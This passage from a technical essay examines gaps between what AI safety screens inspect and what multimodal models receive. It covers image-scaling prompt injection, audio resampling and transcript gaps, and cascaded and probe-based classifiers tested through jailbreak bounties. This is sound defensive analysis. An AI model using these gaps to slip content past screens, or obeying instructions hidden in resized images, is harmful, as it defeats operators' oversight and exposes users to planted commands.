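| Cropping | Cuts the picture to the required shape | Text near an edge may be missing from one version |
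| Division into patches | Cuts the grid into small squares, which the model converts into numbers | The model may receive several sections of the picture, and the screen only one |

A human reviewer normally sees the picture after the third step, when the browser has resized it. The model receives the output of the last step. The screen could copy the picture at any point, and it often resizes that copy again to suit its own network.

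*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of image pipeline. A fixed-resolution pipeline resizes every image to the same square, sometimes padding or cropping it. A dynamic-resolution pipeline adapts to each image's size and mostly keeps its contents at their original scale.

A fixed-resolution screen is likely to miss small text that a dynamic-resolution model can read. If the contract photo is 3,000 pixels wide and the screen shrinks it to 224, letters 40 pixels high end up 3 pixels high, which is too small to read. The model may get the photo at full size and read every word.

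### Pixels that resizing ignores

A resizing program calculates each pixel of the small picture from one or more pixels of the large one. It weights nearby pixels using a rule called a kernel, whose width is the number of pixels it covers in each direction. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced a serious weakness to kernels that are too narrow for the amount of shrinking.

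The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies a single original pixel for each pixel of the resized picture, so its kernel has a width of 1. When it reduces a picture from 4,096 pixels per side to 512, a ratio of 8, it copies one pixel from each 8 × 8 block and ignores the other 63.

For a square picture, let β be the ratio between the old and new side lengths and σ the kernel's width. The share of pixels that affect the result is at most:

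σ² / β².

These are the limits for common methods when β is 8:

| Method | Kernel width | Largest share of pixels read |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/64, or 1.6% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 4/64, or 6.3% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | 16/64, or 25% |
| Area averaging | 8 | 64/64, or 100% |

If the sides of the original image double in length, the share of its pixels that the resizing method uses falls to a quarter of what it was, unless the kernel widens too. The sender chooses the size of the upload, so a method that works well on ordinary photos can ignore nearly all the pixels in a very large image.

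If only the screen shrinks the picture this way, anything in the ignored pixels reaches the model unscreened. If only the model's copy is shrunk, a small fraction of the pixels determines what the model receives, which may look nothing like the original. In one of Quiring and colleagues' examples, a picture of a cat became a picture of a dog when the machine-learning software TensorFlow resized it.

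Researchers had known about the problem for a year. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reported it in cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, warned that the default settings of some common computer vision systems were vulnerable.

### Averaging over the whole area

Area averaging sets each new pixel to the mean of every pixel in its block, so it ignores no pixel and limits the effect of each one. In the 8 × 8 example, turning one pixel from black (0) to white (255) changes the average by 255/64, or about 4 levels. With nearest-neighbour, the same change to the pixel it copies would change the result by the full 255. Controlling the average requires altering a large part of the block, which people can usually see in the full-size picture.

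In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, the image library Pillow used wider kernels the more it shrank a picture, except with its nearest-neighbour method. OpenCV and TensorFlow used narrow, fixed kernels for most methods. This difference strongly affected whether 36 volunteers noticed that pictures had been altered. They missed most of the alterations with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but noticed all of them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

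Quiring and colleagues then designed attacks specifically against area averaging. The attacks always produced the intended small picture, but they left visible traces in every full-size one, so the researchers counted them as failures. That is fair if somebody looks at the full-size picture. An AI agent browsing the web loads pictures that nobody looks at, so the protection depends on an automated screen checking the full-size version.

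Their second defence works with any resizing method. It replaces each pixel the method will read with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours the method will also read. An image classifier then recognised the original subject of at least 99.6% of the altered pictures and gave the usual answer on about 99% of unaltered ones. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, recovered 88% to 98% of the altered pictures.

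Attackers who knew about the median filter had to change about 40% of the pixels around each point to defeat it, and changing even 20% left obvious traces. The filter was much slower than nearest-neighbour resizing, but it took only a little more than a tenth as long as the classifier.

*Decamouflage* (2020) objected that these defences could degrade the picture and were incompatible with existing resizing software, and proposed detecting altered images instead. Quiring and colleagues had argued that detection isn't enough, because a system still has to handle the images it rejects. But Quiring, Müller and Rieck later developed their own detectors in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023). These detectors could reliably identify changes to the whole picture, even when the attacker adapted to them.

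*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) already described the plain form of the attack as easily blocked. The defences were public and required fairly few resources, but developers still had to install them.

### The problem in production AI systems

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) disclosed that several production systems, including Google's Gemini apps, could shrink an innocent-looking image into one containing instructions that the model might follow. Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, displayed the full-size image, not the smaller one the model received. People using Gemini from a command line got no preview.

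Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. This is less convenient, since many phone photos would exceed a low limit. But if users shrink a picture before uploading it, the screen and the model can both process the smaller version.

Trail of Bits says a service that must resize images should show users what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. It considers the strongest defense to be designing the system so that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This limits the damage from planted instructions, however they got in.

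Trail of Bits advises against simply choosing the least vulnerable resizing method. This conflicts with Quiring and colleagues' recommendation of area averaging, but the tests Trail of Bits describes cover only nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing.

Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, later wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that planted instructions in general are not the kind of problem you "solve" and move on.

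### Text that appears only at a small size

Newer evidence supports Trail of Bits' doubts about relying on the resizing method. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures in which a model found no planted instruction at 512 pixels per side but found one after shrinking the picture to 64.

Of 100 such pictures, 68 worked without a defence and 67 worked with area averaging. A median filter, blurring, JPEG compression and random masking made no real difference either. The 2020 defences deal with a few pixels that have too much influence. Averaging preserves coarse patterns, and the text here seems to be part of one, like a mosaic that people can read only from a distance.

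Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares a 512-pixel view of each picture with nine smaller views, made at three sizes with three resizing methods for each size. It rejects the picture if text that is missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. The researchers set its thresholds on one group of pictures and tested it on others.

| Attacker | Altered pictures tested | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Harmless pictures rejected |
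|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't adapt to ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Adapted to ScaleGuard once | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

The adapted pictures were less effective than the others even without ScaleGuard, and ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of them, compared with 40% of the others. In both tests, somewhat more than a third of the pictures that worked without ScaleGuard still worked with it. The 15.0% therefore doesn't mean that ScaleGuard does better against an attacker who knows about it. An attacker who adapted for more than one round might succeed more often.

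The evidence on false alarms is limited. A screen that wrongly rejects 4% of harmless pictures would have about a 6% chance of accepting 70 in a row, and 4% is far more than most operators would tolerate. The harmless pictures were also matched to the altered ones, so the test doesn't cover the scanned letters, posters and screenshots that people upload. ScaleGuard needs ten views of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

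They are careful about the size of the threat. On four commercial models, the average success rate without a defence fell quickly as the small version got larger:

| Size of the small version, pixels per side | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 5.60% |

When the researchers put the pictures on web pages, two AI agents took a suspicious action about 4% of the time, up from about 2% in baseline tests. A service that never shrinks pictures to thumbnails would avoid most of the measured risk without needing extra views.

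### When different images become identical

There are far more possible large images than small ones, so any program that shrinks images must sometimes turn two different images into the same smaller one. Area averaging, for example, can turn a block of black and white pixels into the same grey as a uniformly grey block.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, made pairs of images that become identical when resized, to test whether models can tell when they are missing evidence. In one pair, one image had three marks and the other had two, but after resizing the model received exactly the same numbers for both. A model asked how many marks there are can't do better than chance across the pair. Asking it to think longer or look again doesn't help, because resizing has removed the third mark.

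The researchers used the resizing settings alone to work out when their method could produce such collisions. They checked 20 configurations that used bicubic resizing. Collisions were possible in 17, all of which shrank the picture by a whole-number ratio such as 2 to 1. The other three used fractional ratios, where this method can't produce collisions, though other methods might.

None of the resizing methods the researchers tested prevented collisions at every ratio. Area averaging allowed collisions at every whole-number ratio for which they could reproduce the software's arithmetic. It stops a few pixels from controlling the result, but it still discards detail. A model that receives images at their native resolution avoids these collisions because the images aren't shrunk.

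Giving a model several views of an image doesn't guarantee that a detail survives either. VisualPRM-8B, a model that checks reasoning about pictures, receives nine tiles and a thumbnail of the whole image. In the test, the tiles were at half the original scale and the thumbnail at a sixth. The researchers made 20 pairs of images for it, and the two images in each pair were identical in all ten views.

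Ordinary uploads rarely shrink by an exact whole-number ratio. Cakiroglu and colleagues had to resize 200 benchmark images to create suitable cases, and only 48 yielded a pair. The distinguishing marks were clearly legible at full size in just 8 of those pairs. An attacker, however, can choose an upload's dimensions.

A collision creates a preprocessing gap when the screen receives the small picture and the model receives the large one. If both receive the same small picture, the collision is harmless for screening, because details missing from that picture can't affect the model's output.

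### Screening the exact pixels

The most reliable design is to preprocess the image once and give the result to both the screen and the model. This closes the gap whatever resizing method the service uses, and it doesn't require guessing what an attacker might do.

The screen has to receive everything the model does, including every tile and thumbnail. If the model can later zoom in on part of the picture, the service has to screen the enlarged section too. Cakiroglu and colleagues confirmed that their pairs were identical by comparing cryptographic digests, which are short fingerprints of all the image data the model received. A service could use the same check on the screen's and the model's inputs and hold the request if the digests differed.

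A small screening model may need a smaller image than the main model does. Resizing the shared image again would reopen the gap between what the two models receive, so the screening model should scan it in pieces at full scale. An activation probe avoids this problem because it uses the main model's internal activations. Even with identical pixels, though, a small screening model may fail to recognise blurred or unusual lettering that the main model can read.

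Developers who rent a model usually can't get the exact pixels it receives. They can instead shrink each image to a size the provider accepts unchanged, screen that version, and send it to the model. This works only if the provider documents its size limits and keeps to them. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that outsiders can work out the resizing settings from a model's answers, so keeping those settings secret isn't a substitute.

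### Comparing several scales

A service that doesn't know which version of an image the model will receive can screen several. ScaleGuard is the best-tested example, and it would be reasonable as a second check on images from untrusted websites. Screening ten views of every upload is harder to justify when a service could instead screen the exact pixels the model will receive.

ScaleGuard also looks only for text that appears when a picture is shrunk. If the screen works at a lower resolution than the model, shrinking can instead erase small print that the model can still read. To catch that print, the screen has to examine the picture at full resolution in tiles, much as a text screen examines text in windows. A picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels makes 64 tiles of 512 by 512, and each tile adds another chance of a false alarm, as each window of text does.

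Examining one section more closely would take less computation, but the screen would need a way to select it. When Cakiroglu and colleagues gave a model a higher-resolution crop to help it check reasoning about a picture, its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. Using the correct answers to choose the best of ten crops raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

### Showing the user the processed image

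A preview of the resized image helps when the user is the likely victim, for example someone who uploads a picture from a stranger. It takes little effort to add, and it would have exposed the mismatch in Vertex AI Studio. It doesn't help when the user is trying to get harmful material past the screening, or when an agent processes pictures unattended.

People also miss things that models can read. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports a demonstration by the security company DeepKeep in which a picture that looked blank to people contained an instruction a model could follow. Ordinary users are unlikely to be as careful as the volunteers in the 2020 study, who were looking for more than one subject in each picture.

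The preview has to come from the data the model receives. If the website makes its own small copy with different software, the user may approve a picture that the model never gets. If the model receives nine tiles and a thumbnail, the preview also has to show all ten images, which is a lot to ask someone to check before every question.

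## Audio: transcripts, resampling and segments

Many audio screens transcribe the recording and run a text classifier on the transcript, which keeps costs low and lets an operator reuse an existing screen. But the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, the sound of their voice and anything that isn't speech, and a model that accepts audio directly can respond to all of these.

### From a recording to a verdict

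Suppose someone sends a voice assistant a recording in which a man speaks angrily, stops while something smashes in the background, and speaks again. A transcript-based screen might process it like this:

1. Software resamples the recording, which changes the number of measurements per second to the number the speech recogniser expects.
2. A speech detector keeps the parts with talking and discards the rest, including the smash.
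3. Another program cuts the speech into segments short enough for the recogniser.
4. The recogniser writes down the words, and the anger disappears.
5. A text classifier labels the words harmful or harmless.

In the notation above, the first four steps make up g. A calm recording and a furious recording of the same words can produce the same transcript, and the screen then has to give both the same verdict.

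This mattered less for early voice assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. The model that wrote the reply received only text, so a screen that used the same transcript had no preprocessing gap. Newer voice models process audio directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes one that accepts audio, images, video and text. A developer who upgrades to such a model and keeps the old transcript screen creates a gap, even though the screen itself is unchanged.

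### Why 16 kHz audio stops at 8 kHz

Digital audio is a list of air pressure measurements, called samples. Audio at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples per second. Representing a tone takes at least two samples per cycle, roughly one for the peak and one for the trough, so 16 kHz audio can carry frequencies only up to 8 kHz.

Without a filter, higher tones would turn into lower ones. Sample number n of a tone with frequency f is cos(2πfn / 16,000). For a tone with frequency 16,000 − f, it is:

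cos(2π(16,000 − f)n / 16,000) = cos(2πn − 2πfn / 16,000) = cos(2πfn / 16,000).

At a 16 kHz sampling rate, a 10 kHz tone would produce the same samples as a 6 kHz one. Good resampling software prevents this by removing everything above 8 kHz before resampling.

Speech mostly survives when a screener resamples audio to 16 kHz, which removes frequencies above 8 kHz. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) put the human voice at about 300 to 5,000 Hz and note that developers typically train speech recognisers on 16 kHz audio. But if the protected model receives audio at 48 kHz, which can carry frequencies up to 24 kHz, everything between 8 and 24 kHz reaches it unscreened. The simplest fix, as with image resizing, is to resample once and give the result to both the screener and the model.

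### Thirty-second segments

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used public speech recogniser, takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 480,000 samples at 16 kHz. Its code includes a function that pads or trims any recording to that length. A developer who called this function once on an hour-long recording would transcribe less than 1% of it, and a text classifier screening the transcript would never receive the rest.

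Splitting the hour into 120 segments avoids the truncation but may cut a word or sentence in two. Overlapping the segments helps, as it does for text, though the software then has to merge the words it transcribed twice.

Some models accept far longer recordings. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a limit of about 8.4 hours of audio per prompt, or 1,008 segments of 30 seconds. If a screen judged each segment separately, with a 0.1% false alarm rate per segment and independent errors, it would flag about 64% of harmless recordings of that length.

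In a live conversation, software also has to decide when the speaker has finished. OpenAI says its earlier voice models relied on silence and could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn. A screen that checked each turn separately might then receive only part of a request at a time.

### Words that nobody said

A transcript can also contain words that aren't in the recording. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as adding violence or implying false authority.

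Those two rates imply that about 0.38% of transcripts contain a harmful invention. If a screen flagged them all, these alarms alone would be several times as frequent as all those from Anthropic's newer text screen, which flagged 0.05% of traffic. The real effect is probably smaller, partly because a false claim of authority wouldn't set off most safety classifiers. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also notes that inventions are more common in recordings with long pauses, which people with aphasia often need.

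The problem is much worse for recordings with no speech, where any text is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that Barański and colleagues found Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of them, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version on their own test set, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which sounds the researchers choose. Three recognisers other than Whisper wrote text for 25% to 29% of the noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026).

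Developers can reduce these errors. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal states and cut the rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% without that loss. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes a cruder approach and lists text that Whisper often invents, so that software can find and remove it.

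A speech detector can also help by discarding silence and noise before they reach Whisper. But it discards the smash in the background too, so an operator who cares about such sounds needs a separate detector for them.

### What OpenAI says it screens

GPT-4o processed audio directly, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows that its moderation relied largely on text. An existing moderation model checked transcripts of the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and the system blocked a reply if either contained harmful language. While GPT-4o spoke, a separate classifier analysed its audio, but not the user's, and cut off the conversation if the voice didn't match the approved one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct.

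OpenAI tested GPT-4o's own behaviour by converting its text safety tests into synthetic speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech may not represent background noise, people talking over each other or differences in intonation. It also reported anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less reliable.

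The newer documents are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says the system checks inputs and outputs during a conversation, and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says "active classifiers" can halt conversations on its service for developers. Neither says whether the classifiers use audio, transcripts or both, so outsiders can't tell which gaps remain. Testers tried child-like voices, impersonation and altered audio on GPT-Live, but with the system-level safeguards switched off, so their results reflect the model's training and not the screen.

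Developers using GPT-Live-1 can get transcripts from the model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026). Screening these transcripts avoids the need for a second speech recogniser, which would add its own errors, but the transcripts lack tone and background sound. GPT-Live-1 also hands harder questions to another model. If the handover is in text, an ordinary text screen can check exactly what the second model receives.

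### AudioGuard

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a screen that uses both the sound and the words of a recording. Its audio part, SoundGuard, is a small classifier on top of a speaker-recognition network. It scores a recording for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and six kinds of sound, including gunfire and cries of distress.

The other part transcribes the recording with Whisper and passes the text to TextGuard, a version of Google's small language model Gemma 3 that Kang and colleagues trained for moderation. TextGuard labels the text safe or assigns it to one of 15 categories of harm.

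A list of rules then combines the scores. A rule applies only if every score it names reaches its threshold. For example:

child's voice ≥ 0.5 and sexual content ≥ 0.5 → block.

A recording that scores 0.8 and 0.7 triggers this rule, but one that scores 0.8 and 0.3 doesn't. Rules can allow a recording, block it or send it for review. An operator can change the rules without retraining either classifier.

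Requiring both classifiers to flag a recording reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. Suppose their errors are independent. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless recordings, both flag only 0.25%, but if each catches 90% of the recordings it should, both catch only 81%. Flagging a file when either classifier does, as Incer and colleagues did with malware, raises recall but increases false alarms.

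Kang and colleagues tested the system on their own benchmark, which covers 17 languages and more than 50 speakers. It has 13,535 English examples, based on the safety policies of more than 20 audio platforms. For the other languages, they translated 1,350 of these and made new synthetic speech. Half of the examples in the English speech set are harmless but likely to cause false alarms, such as a lesson that mentions a sensitive subject.

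The researchers kept a harmful recording only if ordinary transcript moderation had missed it. The benchmark is therefore a good test of what audio can add, but it can't measure how often transcript screens fail on normal traffic.

| Result | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, sound and content both correct | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Speech, content alone | 93.6% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
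| Sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Average over seven test sets | 87.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| Seconds per recording | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

On speech, AudioGuard's large lead over Gemini 3 comes almost entirely from recognising voices, since the two judged the words about equally well. To get the sound label right, Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio had to name the celebrity in a fixed format. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. If GPT-Audio has similar training, some of its errors may be refusals, but Kang and colleagues don't report how many were.

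Some of the figures also conflict. On recordings made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard got both labels right 89.0% of the time, but SoundGuard alone got the sound label right 79.0% of the time. A joint score can't be higher than either of its parts on the same recordings. Gemini 3's score on sounds without speech is 74.9% in one comparison and 57.3% in another, though both should measure the same thing. A dedicated sound detector probably helps, but I wouldn't rely on the exact margins.

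Kang and colleagues give no separate false alarm rate. TextGuard misclassified 6.4% of the speech recordings. If half of those recordings were harmless, as in the English speech set, its false alarm rate could be as high as 12.8%. Ordinary traffic would cause fewer alarms than these deliberately awkward examples, but operators want rates of a few hundredths of a percent. Changing every threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced average accuracy on the benchmark from 87% to 36%, and changing them all to 0.9 reduced it to 40%.

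The speed comparison favours AudioGuard because it ran on a local graphics card, while Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio ran on remote servers and their times include network delays. Even 1.4 seconds is long for a conversation, given that GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds on average to respond. A voice service would have to either keep the user waiting or let the model start speaking and interrupt it if the check finds a problem.

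TextGuard also works less well outside English, the only language in its training data. Its F1 score was 0.86 in English, 0.69 in French and 0.56 in Hindi. Speech recognition errors were easier to handle. Kang and colleagues converted training text to speech and back so that TextGuard learned from realistic transcription errors, and its accuracy on speech rose from 90.2% to 93.6%.

### Judging the audio, the transcript or both

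In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) compared the two kinds of input on spoken conversations. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and made 24,000 harmful versions, each with one turn changed to include one of eight categories of harm at one of five levels of severity. AI judges then scored every dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

Let s₀ be a judge's average score for the harmless dialogues and sᵢ its average at severity i. Ivry and Watanabe define sensitivity as the smallest of the five drops:

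sensitivity = min(s₀ − s₁, s₀ − s₂, …, s₀ − s₅).

A judge with a sensitivity near zero barely reacts to at least one level of harm. Sensitivity here describes average scores, not the share of dialogues that a screen would flag, so it differs from recall.

On the full set, the text-only model Llama had the highest sensitivity, 0.457, when it read perfect transcripts. With transcripts from a large version of Whisper, its sensitivity fell to 0.282, although Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the harmful turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a verdict can depend on very few words, so a small error in the wrong place removes the evidence. A smaller version of Whisper made more than twice as many errors, but Llama's sensitivity was about the same, 0.288. Word error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a transcript will work for screening.

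Adding audio had mixed results. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.154 with audio alone and 0.280 with a perfect transcript, with or without the audio. MERaLiON did best with audio alone, at 0.229. Adding audio to the transcript made almost no difference for Qwen2-Audio. A separate comparison of six audio models gives quite different values for some of the same judges, so small differences between inputs may not be meaningful.

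Even with Whisper's errors, Llama matched the best of these three audio judges. This supports screening transcripts, but the harm in this benchmark is mostly in the words, because a language model rewrote the text of a turn before software turned it into speech. AudioGuard's benchmark leans towards harm in the sound itself. Neither benchmark shows how often harm in real conversations depends on sound.

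Some of the judges responded to more than words. When Ivry and Watanabe made the speech unintelligible but kept its timing and changes in loudness, the audio still measurably affected some judges' scores, though it didn't always improve the judging.

Llama's sensitivity was high, but it depended strongly on where in the dialogue the harmful turn appeared, with an average difference of 0.31 between the first turn and the last. For Qwen2-Audio with transcripts alone, the difference was about 0.03. An operator should therefore test a judge with the recogniser it will use in production, and with harmful turns in different parts of the conversation.

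### Filtering out what people can't hear

A recogniser or model can also respond to sounds that people don't notice. With Dompteur (2021), Eisenhofer and colleagues tried to bring a speech recogniser closer to human hearing. One filter removed frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Another removed sounds too quiet for people to hear, including those hidden by a louder sound at a nearby frequency. They then trained the recogniser on the filtered audio.

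If S is the strength of a sound at some moment and frequency, and H is the level at which people start to hear it, the second filter keeps the sound only if:

S > H + Φ.

Setting Φ to zero removes just what people can't hear. A higher value also removes faint but audible sounds.

| Version | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 5.90% | 50 of 50 |
| Both filters, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 |
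| Both filters, Φ = 14 decibels | 7.83% | 0 of 50 |

The attackers knew everything about the system. With Φ at zero, they still succeeded every time but had to add more noise. The goal was to make tampering audible rather than impossible, and in a listening test with 355 people, altered recordings were easy to tell from ordinary ones. The main result, that attackers had to add 24 decibels more noise on average, comes from a stricter setting at which only 2 of 50 attacks worked.

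Audible traces of tampering, like visible traces in altered pictures, help only if a person notices them, and nobody at the company is listening when an AI agent answers its phone. Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested Kaldi, an older kind of speech recogniser, on sentences read aloud from a newspaper, so a model that takes audio directly would need its own tests.

Putting the filters in front of an existing recogniser without retraining it can also make it less accurate. When the researchers fed audio from the hearing filter to a version of Kaldi that they hadn't retrained, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. A service that filters the screen's copy of a recording also has to filter the model's copy, or it opens a new gap between the audio each receives.

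## Layered screening and inputs that cannot be fully read

A cascade saves compute by running a more capable screen only on the inputs that a lighter screen flags as suspicious. If the lighter screen clears a harmful input, the more capable one never receives it.

### Harm that the cheap screen clears

If the lightweight first screen escalates 95% of harmful inputs and the more compute-intensive second screen flags 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A perfect second screen could raise it only to 95%.

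False alarm rates multiply too, which makes cascades attractive. If the first screen escalates 10% of harmless inputs and the second flags 1% of harmless inputs, the cascade flags only 0.1%. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that this multiplication assumes independent errors. Two screens built from the same model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, and in the extreme case the second screen adds nothing. The paper recommends a second screen that differs in an important way, such as a model from another company or a rule that checks something the first screen can't.

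A more cautious cascade clears an input only when two checks agree that it is harmless. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes one for water networks, where the screen has to tell cyberattacks from faults and ordinary fluctuations. A language model reviews any input on which the checks disagree or the fast screen fails to return a verdict. If each check misses 10% of harmful inputs and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If each also wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs, the reviewer handles 9.75% of them.

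### Working out the cost

Let c be the cheap screen's cost as a share of the costly one's, and e the share of traffic it escalates. Compared with running the costly screen on everything, the cascade costs:

c + e.

In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first screen used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 43% (0.333 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second screen on everything. The first screen accounted for 77% of that (0.333/0.433). Halving the escalations would lower the total only to 38%, but halving the first screen's compute would lower it to 27%.

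By the same formula, a screen that costs a third as much as the expensive one saves money only if it clears more than a third of traffic.

With three stages, judging each one this way can give the wrong answer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example in which the stages cost 1, 2 and 100. The cheapest stage settles only 10% of traffic, so it seems to add 1 to the average cost and save only 0.2. But the middle stage would have escalated that 10% to the most expensive stage. The average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8 with the cheapest stage and 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 without it. A designer should therefore compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without each stage.

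### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic's older system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Further testing showed that harmful content spread across a long input could get past these separate checks.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes its reply, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, so it can detect a reply that looks harmless only out of context. Pieces of a request that looked harmless in the prompt often become recognisable once the model starts to answer. The service stores the results of processing the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to repeat that work for every batch.

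To compare the systems, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past them. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as well for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Cost, older system = 100 | Live traffic refused |
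|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier more than halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected to find about four in 226,000 queries, and about a fifth of the time they would have found two or fewer by chance. The search times also suggest an improvement. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the older system, taking an average of 27 hours, but only one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered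 much.

### Making the exchange classifier affordable

To reduce compute, Anthropic's researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a newer version of the original one. The smaller classifier escalates suspicious exchanges to the second one instead of refusing them, so the researchers could set it to flag nearly everything in their collection of past attacks without annoying users. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade and other changes.

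They then replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe that reads every layer of the guarded model. Its training averages scores over 16 tokens, much as Google's rolling probe averages them over ten. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 from earlier attacks. It did better than the smaller classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less similar to the larger classifier's. This supports the advice in *Agentic Security* to use different kinds of evidence. However, the researchers cut all the exchanges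 to 20,000 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very long prompts on which some of Google's probes failed.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5%. The system then decides on those exchanges using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Anthropic estimates the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

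The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Anthropic's later version of the older design already refused 0.073%, and both systems in between refused less than the final one. Most of the drop therefore came before the exchange classifier was introduced, and the probe mainly reduced the compute needed.

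Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. That is impressive for a system that uses so little compute, but it doesn't show that the final system is safer than the cascade before it. At the earlier cascade's rate, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about half the time.

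The earlier cascade also had weaknesses that the reward programme didn't reveal. No participant found a single method that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Choosing what to do with unread material

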